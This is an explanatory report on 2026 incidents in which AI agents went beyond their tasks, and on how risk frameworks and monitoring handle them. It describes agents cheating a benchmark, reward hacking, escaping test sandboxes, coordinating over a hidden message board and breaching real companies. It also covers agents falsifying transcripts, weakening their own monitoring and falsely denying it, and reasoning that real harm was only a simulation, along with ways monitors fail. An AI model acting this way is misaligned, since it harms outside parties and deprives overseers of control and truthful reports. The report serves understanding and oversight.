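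Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some were probably impossible. The agents rarely gave up on these unsolved tasks. Instead, they looked for ways to cheat. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate, but they found that they could leave messages for one another on a server that supplied them with software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on OpenAI's premises to study the incident for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They counted about 1,200 agents that used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages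 and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package server. They collected login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They went from running code on one server to controlling machines in several parts of the network in less than 13 hours.

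OpenAI says that the agents were looking for solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues think that they mainly wanted to learn how it was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the right answers, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents may have attacked a company to get past an obstacle that did not exist. Some agents joined in even though they had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

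OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar conduct more likely. During one of the training runs that produced the prototype, agents increasingly probed systems they had no legitimate reason to access.

It is still unclear how much each cause contributed. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and more than 1,000 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their findings, but the investigators say they noted any important removals.

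OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the attack. On 27 June, staff followed up an alert and found agents using the package server as a message board, but decided not to stop the test. On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised server offline, and over two days blocked the routes the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents built a new message board by a different method, and by the end of 9 July one had found another way onto the internet. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents might be responsible.

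### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases from that search, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

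| Model | What it did | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one | Took login details and user data, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package on a public site | 15 real systems installed it, and the model used stolen login details to enter a security firm's database | Kept reasoning that it was in a simulation |
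| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the fictional one | Broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Gained access to third parties' systems | Not yet analysed in the same depth |

In July, Anthropic said the first three incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models appeared to treat everything they encountered as part of the exercise. It withdrew that judgment in September, after rerunning the models from different points in the transcripts.

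When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to think it came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. The internal research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July, because that model continued the attack in most reruns.

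Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the incidents, which it considers serious but not "a new kind of misalignment". Each involved one agent pursuing the task it had been given, and Anthropic found no sign of wider goals or of attempts to avoid oversight.

When AISI tested Mythos 5 on a similar exercise, AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, as was then its normal practice, so the configuration mistake can't explain this case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%). The cyber safeguards were off, so the figure doesn't show how often customers' agents would do the same.

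### Incidents with less public detail

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay is a separate problem, because the government could not contain the intrusion before it knew about it.

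By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These cases show that the Hugging Face breach was not an isolated event, but we can't tell from them how common such behaviour is without knowing how many agents OpenAI ran and how thoroughly it searched their records.

Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October are harder to blame on an artificial hacking exercise. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said that this could be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

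In late September, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns about whether it stayed within its scope and authorisation and how it reported back to users. No public harm followed, since the model had not been released. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by those terms. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

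The two faults are worse together. If an agent exceeds its authority but reports this honestly, its owner can undo the damage or take away its access, but a false report gives the owner no reason to check.

### How much of this is loss of control?

The tendency to act outside instructions is the best-documented part of this risk. Models from two companies went outside their tasks without being asked, and sometimes continued after identifying a target as real. Their goal was narrow, which was to pass a test. But internet access, passwords and administrator rights are useful for almost any goal, so a system can do widespread damage even when its goal is narrow.

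Companies gave models much of the opportunity to act outside their instructions by connecting them to the internet by mistake, or by running them with reduced safeguards and too little supervision. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the prototype because it had underestimated what the model could do.

The evidence for this ability is only partial. The agents found unknown flaws and got into a real company's systems, and their successors found a new route after OpenAI had closed the old one. But when OpenAI traced the activity to its tests, it stopped them, and by 25 July it had shut down all training and use of the prototype. No incident here involved a model that kept running after its developer tried to switch it off. During the attack, OpenAI could have stopped its agents but didn't know it needed to. That was a temporary failure of oversight, much less serious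 than a scenario in which people know what is happening and can do nothing about it.

### Poor isolation or a new cause?

One objection is that these were ordinary engineering failures. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues for separating what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted, and denies that thousands of recorded actions amount to a rogue AI. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI says the fundamentals of security still apply, such as giving each program only the access it needs and keeping systems separate.

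In early experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it normally uses for its coding product reduced the models' tendency to compromise other systems by a factor of more than 100. An automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

This objection explains why the harm reached real companies, but not why the agents attempted it. A faulty program usually repeats the same error until somebody fixes it, but after OpenAI closed the first routes in July, the agents found others within days. AISI's test also shows that a model can go beyond what it is allowed to do even when the testers have deliberately opened the connection.

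Better isolation is the most urgent remedy, and it would have prevented most of the damage. It can't be the only one, because an agent's usefulness depends largely on what it can access. A company that wants an agent to answer its email or repair its servers has to give it access to them. Making agents misbehave a hundred times less often would also help, but a company that then runs a hundred times as many agents can expect as many incidents as before.

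### The insider comparison

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offers another argument for treating the risk as familiar. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), he thinks companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

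Organisations have long guarded against insiders. Banks limit what each employee can see, require two people to approve large payments, keep records and investigate anomalies. These measures don't depend on knowing an employee's motives, which makes them useful for AI models, whose motives nobody can reliably determine. They would also have helped in 2026, because OpenAI had given many agents the same login details for the package server, which is poor practice with human staff too.

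But some of these measures work less well on a model. Requiring two approvals helps because two employees are unlikely to be dishonest in the same way at the same time. If each has a 1% chance of approving a fraudulent payment, and their decisions are independent, the chance that both approve it is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. Two copies of one model share their weights and may share a fault. If whatever misleads one always misleads the other, the chance stays at one in 100. Using a different model as the second checker would help, though models trained on similar data may still have some weaknesses in common.

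A model's reasoning can also mislead the monitor checking it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Monitors that block actions as they happen did better. Records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts they evaluated, made by agents trying to fool the scorer. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read.

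Running many copies of a system makes rare faults happen regularly. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. An employee who did ten tasks a day would need more than nine years to do 23,500, and might never cause concern. A company that starts 23,500 agents a week should expect about one bad run a week, if the rate stays the same.

Agents also work quickly. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity and requires about 20% more computing. An alarm that early would have been soon enough to interrupt the Hugging Face attack, which lasted for days, but an agent with the right access could delete a database in seconds.

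Finally, employers learn whom to trust by watching people over time, but this may not work for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. In the Mythos 5 case, the reverse happened. The model's reasoning treated the real world as a test, a mistake few employees would make, and used this to excuse real harm.

The insider comparison therefore helps in choosing which defences to build first, but it is a poor way to predict how well they will work. Limited access and a working stop button can be applied to agents with little change. Second approvals, record-keeping and trust based on past conduct need redesigning, which is a reason to treat agents as a separate class of risk even within an existing security department.

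### What changes when agents work in groups

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did things together that they could not have done alone. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the rest. One investigator, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the case "a major warning shot". OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a group of automated agents mounting an attack without authorisation.

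Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), published in November, suggests that agents can pick up bad conduct from one another. It reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, so the agents were not simply learning that cheating works. The cheating also carried over to new tasks.

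In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A simple model shows why this could matter in a large group. If k other agents see each cheat, and each of them copies it with probability q, one cheat leads on average to

R = k × q

new ones. Cheating dies out if R is below 1 and spreads if it is above 1. With q at 0.44, two observers give an R of 0.88 and three give 1.32. Adding one more observer to each agent's view could therefore change a problem that fades into one that grows. The true threshold may be higher, because some of the agents in Vaid's networks could have had several cheating neighbours.

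Cheating on an assigned task is much less serious than attacking a company, and an experimenter's network is simpler than a real workplace. Still, Vaid's results and the Hugging Face transcripts both show a weakness in testing agents one at a time. A developer could test a model on its own, find that it almost never cheats, and then deploy it in teams where it often does. Baronchelli makes the same point from his own research, where group size could change the outcome.

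Group behaviour matters to whether the risk is new mainly because it defeats a safeguard, the assumption that a model's behaviour when tested alone predicts its behaviour at work. Agents can cause harm without a group, since Anthropic's incidents each involved agents working alone. Group behaviour is also familiar from people, who copy colleagues who get away with something.

### Why METR judged the risk to be low

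None of these incidents caused a catastrophe, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause one soon. It claims that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting in secret, and very unlikely to have an unknown kind of severe misalignment that is present across their behaviour. If a model did have such misalignment, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that Anthropic's safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm, so the argument depends heavily on the first two claims.

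In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not all of its reasoning. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

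The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication but did not remove anything.

The reviewers' reason for reassurance is temporary. If a model is safe because it can't do enough damage, reviewers need a new argument for a more capable successor, even if its tendencies are exactly the same. How long the current argument holds depends on how quickly models improve, and AI may now be affecting that speed.

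### AI that speeds up AI research

OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a separate danger under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what researchers had in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time between model generations to a fifth of its 2024 length and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High, so it treats the model as a powerful assistant to its researchers, not a replacement for them.

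Faster research could cause harm indirectly, because new abilities could arrive before anyone has tested the last ones or prepared for them. If developing a generation of models took four weeks instead of 20, an eight-week laboratory trial like Active Site's would be two generations out of date when it ended. Developers might also rely on models to design and check their successors, so a hidden fault in one model could affect the next.

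Helping with some of the work is very different from speeding up all of it. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to predict how much a faster component will improve a computer. If programming is half of the work and AI makes it ten times faster, research as a whole goes only about 1.8 times faster:

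1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8

Even if AI did its share instantly, it would have to do 80% of the work to make research five times faster. The remaining 20% might include waiting for experiments to finish on scarce chips, or deciding which results to believe. People who expect a sudden acceleration think AI will take over these parts too, while sceptics expect at least one of them to remain slow.

Self-improvement is an unusual class of risk because it mainly changes other risks. It could shorten the time before novices can get dangerous help in biology, and before an agent can resist shutdown. People have long used tools to build better tools, including computers to design computer chips, but a cycle that needs few human decisions and moves faster than people can check it would be new. OpenAI's High rating does not show that this has happened, but the company's *Pacing model development in an era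 of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites rapid progress in its internal research, along with the Hugging Face breach and Astra's cyber abilities, as a reason to strengthen safeguards during training.

The most detailed outside assessment is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

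Outsiders can't easily judge how close the call was. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR reports that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about what it shows overall.

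## Do the existing risk categories need to be redrawn?

A developer's list of risk categories largely determines which dangers it tests for, what it reports and when it holds a model back. A danger that fits no category may get none of this attention. But adding a category makes old and new records harder to compare.

### Three ways of sorting

Companies mostly sort risks by capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. This suits developers, who can test what a model is able to do before anyone uses it to cause harm.

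The *International AI Safety Report* sorts risks by cause into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks, its term for risks from wide deployment across society. Knowing the cause of a risk often helps identify a remedy, such as catching criminals or fixing faulty products.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, defines the risks it covers largely by the size of the harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with Californian and European rules, puts the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. The law also counts serious injuries, and it covers only harm caused in certain ways, such as through help with weapons of mass destruction or a model's escape from its developer's control.

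The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows what each method leaves out.

| Sorted by | Where the breach belongs | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Cybersecurity | Nobody ordered the attack, and it began during a test |
| Cause | Malfunction | The agents were skilled enough to break into a real company |
| Harm | Below California's threshold | The same agents could have reached a more dangerous target |

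OpenAI already had a category that describes the breach well. Long-range Autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It is one of OpenAI's Research Categories, which cover capabilities the company studies but doesn't yet track. The category had no capability threshold of its own, and its main effect was to require a report on safeguards against misalignment once a model was High or Critical in some other category, so a more exact label would have done little good without rules attached to it.

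A threshold based on harm has a different weakness because it ignores losses that build up slowly. For example, the AI-related complaints that the FBI received in 2025 averaged about $40,000 in losses. Even ten times as many complaints would not have met a threshold that applies to a single incident. The threshold is reasonable for a law about catastrophes, but regulators can't use it to decide whether AI fraud is a serious problem.

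### What the current lists contain

The lists overlap more than their different principles would suggest. Nearly all include cyberattack and biological weapons, and most include some form of loss of control. They differ mainly on manipulation and on who can add a category.

| Document | Main categories | How a new category gets in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, self-improvement | OpenAI reviews its lists periodically or when it learns something significant |
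| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control | OpenAI updates it as its processes and the law change |
| EU code of practice (2025) | The same four | Developers must also look for other systemic risks from their own models |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic harm by listed routes | The legislature amends the law |

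Under EU law, "systemic risk" means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. It can include harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The EU code therefore requires developers that sign it to assess four named risks and to work out, from incidents and from what they know about their model, whether it poses others. This is the most open procedure of the four in the table, but it depends on how thoroughly the developer looks for other risks. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts do not agree on what would qualify.

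New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles California's law. The version the legislature passed in June set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Hochul signed it on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's. Without those amendments, a disaster that killed 60 people would have met California's casualty threshold but not New York's.

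Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version in February 2026 and has had a separate compliance framework since December 2025. Its August 2026 risk report has sections on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on automated research, so the company now treats what its models might do unprompted as a separate subject. Google DeepMind has listed harmful manipulation as a risk since September 2025. It also covers instrumental reasoning, a model's ability to work out that steps such as evading oversight would help it reach a goal.

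OpenAI's 2025 revision split the earlier version's single Model Autonomy category into three. OpenAI put only self-improvement on the tracked list because it judged that the threat models for the other two, Long-range Autonomy and a model's ability to survive and copy itself, were not mature enough.

OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons down to the Research Categories. It explained that building a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge and hard-to-obtain materials, and that nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. It did not think these weapons had become less dangerous.

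### How companies look for risks they have not named

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The team, from the non-profit SaferAI, adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A score of 0% means that a framework does not mention a practice, 10% that it barely acknowledges the practice, and 100% that it meets the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

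All 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% on finding new kinds of risk. The team was looking for open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore a model without a list of dangers to check. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but no company committed to a process for discovering risks outside its existing categories.

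This weakness is harder to fix than most of the others. The team calculated that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by copying its peers' best practice on every criterion, but there is almost nothing to copy for finding new risks.

The scores assess companies' written frameworks, not their conduct. For instance, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper, but the team gave no credit for this work because Anthropic's framework did not include a commitment to do it. The team also scored the version of Anthropic's policy that was current in May 2025, so its findings may not apply to the version that replaced it. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which ranked third.

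The standard doesn't require companies to list unknown dangers in advance. Engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor or an aircraft might fail. According to Jackson and colleagues, this isn't possible for frontier AI, because the models are general and people use them in open-ended settings, so companies have reason to search more widely. Even if a company can't predict what its testers will find, it can promise them time, access to the model and a way to report surprises to the people who set the thresholds.

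OpenAI used to put more emphasis on looking for unknown risks. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which summarizes the framework's first version from December 2023, lists identifying them among the processes the framework set up. The 2025 version instead describes reviewing the risk categories when the company learns something new. That works only if someone is looking for new risks or if the risks become obvious without a search.

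SB 53 may even discourage companies from adding risk categories to their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A company that adds a category and commits to testing for it therefore risks a fine if it breaks that commitment, a risk it could avoid by leaving the category out. Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring every developer to search for new risks, as the EU code does.

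### Persuasion as a test case

Persuasion is the clearest example of companies and regulators disagreeing about a category. OpenAI tracked it in its first framework. By April 2025 its recent models had reached the "medium" level for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). That month OpenAI removed the category because the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm, which covers only mass casualties and enormous economic losses.

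OpenAI still forbade people from using its products to manipulate political views, investigated influence operations, and supported laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. It argued that many of the risks need solutions across society. But under its framework, no level of persuasive ability would now delay a release.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later. Stelling and colleagues found that, of the 12 companies, only Google DeepMind covered all four domains they looked for: manipulation, cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research.

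The best evidence on how well chatbots persuade came out after both decisions. In December 2025 the journal *Science* published experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. Model size and tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

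In the same month, *Nature* published experiments conducted around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effect was around ten points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland. These are large effects for political messages, but the participants had agreed to have the conversation. A real campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot, and its opponents could use one too.

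Suppose, for illustration, that ten million people vote, that a campaign gets 5% of them to talk to its chatbot, and that 4% of those switch sides:

10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 20,000 votes

Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 40,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points, which would be enough to decide only a very close election.

Under OpenAI's definition, the severity of this outcome is roughly zero, because nobody has died and there is no economic loss to count unless someone can trace one to the winner's later decisions. The same outcome may be serious under the EU's definition, which directly counts harm to fundamental rights or to society. OpenAI and the EU could accept the same experimental results and still classify the risk differently, because their definitions count different harms.

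They also disagree about when to act. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release is a better defence against influence operations than testing a model beforehand. Hackenburg's results give this some support, since so much of the effect came from how people had trained and prompted the models. A test of the released model with ordinary prompts could miss how persuasive a determined campaign could make it. But the experiments also show that persuasion can be measured, and a developer could run its tests with prompts that push the model to be persuasive, just as it already tries to bring out a model's full hacking ability.

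OpenAI's documents now differ on the question. Its Frontier Governance Framework lists harmful manipulation, as the EU code requires, and defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including election interference. The framework describes three tiers of increasing danger for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, and it calls the company's approach to manipulation "exploratory". Manipulation is therefore back on a list, but the framework still sets no level of ability that would trigger stronger safeguards against it.

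OpenAI has a good case for not halting development over the level of persuasion measured so far, but a weaker one for leaving persuasion off both lists in its Preparedness Framework. The Research Categories are for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and a model that could reliably talk officials or employees into dangerous acts would fit that description.

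### Why OpenAI is rewriting its framework

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Constantin reported that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. In its own post, OpenAI wrote more mildly that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the document dates from 2023, and models were now approaching or reaching thresholds that its writers had only imagined.

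One problem was that the framework gave little guidance on what to do at those thresholds. If a model reached the Critical level, the 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but the framework did not specify them itself. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update, and OpenAI released Astra while the 2025 version was still in force.

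By then OpenAI had published stricter rules for its research systems, paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It's debatable whether this satisfied the instruction to halt. OpenAI slowed down and described new safeguards in announcements, but the framework outsiders would use to check its conduct still had no Critical standard.

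The other problem was timing, because the framework mainly required tests and safeguards before OpenAI deployed a model, either to the public or widely within the company. It allowed for testing during development if OpenAI's forecasts suggested a severe risk. But the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, and OpenAI had underestimated it, so the forecasts gave no reason to test it during development.

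OpenAI used to focus its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its largest training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model had tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

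No new version of the framework had appeared by early December. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still assesses models under the three categories from 2025. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published a day later, arranges safeguards by stage: containing models during research, watching them closely during internal use, and guarding against both misuse and misalignment after release. So far, OpenAI has changed when its safeguards apply but not its risk categories.

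### What recorded incidents suggest

If generative AI were causing many new kinds of harm, those harms should start to appear in incident records. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 incidents from two public databases. Two researchers read each case and recorded up to two harms, who suffered them, and every contributing failure.

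Malicious use was the most common failure, with 198 cases, or 40% of incidents. Many involved deepfakes made for fraud, false political stories or sexual images of real people. Undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI contributed to 80 incidents, and false statements by a model to 56. Of the 41 types of harm on the final list, only one, which the team called "overburdening ecosystems", was missing from the earlier literature they had reviewed. For instance, several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that they stopped accepting submissions online.

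This is good evidence that existing lists cover most of the harms people report, but weaker evidence that the harms are old. The team began with two earlier lists, one written specifically for generative AI, so a recent harm could still count as familiar. Starting from a list also makes it easier to fit a case into an existing category than to notice that it needs a new one.

Li's team had to revise its list of causes much more than its list of harms. The team started from a catalogue of engineering failures, but many of its cases didn't fit because the software had done what its user wanted, so it added several failures that arise from use. Most of the people harmed in these cases were not using the system themselves, whereas in an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, most were. Safety features designed to protect customers do little for a woman whose face appears in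 a fake video, and she never agreed to any terms of service.

The databases also have gaps where new dangers would be most likely to appear. They record single events, so they tend to miss harm that accumulates, such as the loss of a skill over years. Companies have had little reason to report what goes wrong inside their laboratories, and the agent incidents of 2026 came after the study. Very rare disasters may be missing by chance alone. If one incident in 1,000 were catastrophic, and the databases were a random sample, the chance of finding none among 499 would be

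0.999⁴⁹⁹ ≈ 61%

### Keeping the old labels and adding to them

The main argument for keeping the existing categories is that they make it possible to compare years and companies. When OpenAI split Model Autonomy into three and dropped its "low" and "medium" levels, it made changes in its models since 2023 harder to track. Its ratings under the later framework don't show whether the models passed "medium" for persuasion. Comparison between companies matters more now that OpenAI itself is calling for common rules, in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November.

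Old categories also connect new events to existing law. Courts and police know what theft and extortion are, and victims of deepfake fraud can report it without waiting for a new crime to be created. Lawmakers have used existing crimes to help define even the least familiar danger, loss of control. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows California's law in defining it to include anything a model does on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

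New categories are worth adding when risks need different remedies. A criminal's misuse of a model needs a different remedy from an agent's unauthorised attack during a test. Someone who files both under "cybersecurity" may assign them to a team that can fix only one.

These arguments conflict only if each incident can have only one label. Developers could instead use tags, as the FBI does for fraud that involves AI, to record the harm, the capability involved, whether a person intended the result, and the stage at which it happened. The Hugging Face breach would be tagged as unauthorised access and data theft, using cyber skills, without human intent, during testing. It could then be found both by people comparing thefts across years and by people looking for agents that exceed their instructions.

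With four capabilities, two answers on intent and three stages, this gives

4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations

before counting types of harm. A company could not write a separate policy for each, and would not need to. It could attach each safeguard to one tag, so that isolation from the internet applies to everything in the testing stage and identity checks apply wherever a person might misuse the model.

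A record of the incidents that fit the list badly would help reveal dangers that nobody has thought of, which tags alone would not do. If reviewers had to mark every incident they found hard to classify, as Li's team did with the flooded magazines, regulators could track the share of such incidents from year to year. One in 500 would suggest that the list was adequate, while 50 in 500 would be a strong reason to redraw it.

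## Why do experts still disagree about whether the dangers are new?

Incident records show what AI systems have already done, but much of the public argument in the autumn of 2026 was about what they would do next. Among people who had read about the same incidents, some expected a catastrophe within a few years, while others expected slower change that institutions could manage. Some suspected that talk of catastrophe mainly helped the companies that sell AI.

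### The case that little time remains

The fear that machines might take control is much older than generative AI. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that they eventually would, as Veiga recalls. In 2026, some of the people who built the technology began to say that this could happen within months or years.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little economic damage, but Amodei argued that more capable agents that were equally misaligned could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that in six to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet with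 a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 "made little sense", because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he is asking for progress to slow but not stop.

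Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto in November that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to control it. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him comparing the task to asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult".

The main speaker at those lectures was Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, which he put at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth, and that even a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin,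 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year if development did not slow down.

If these figures all rest on the same assumptions, they show how he divides the risk between capability and propensity. A 10% chance of takeover and a 33% chance of a system capable of it imply that such a system would take over about three times in ten:

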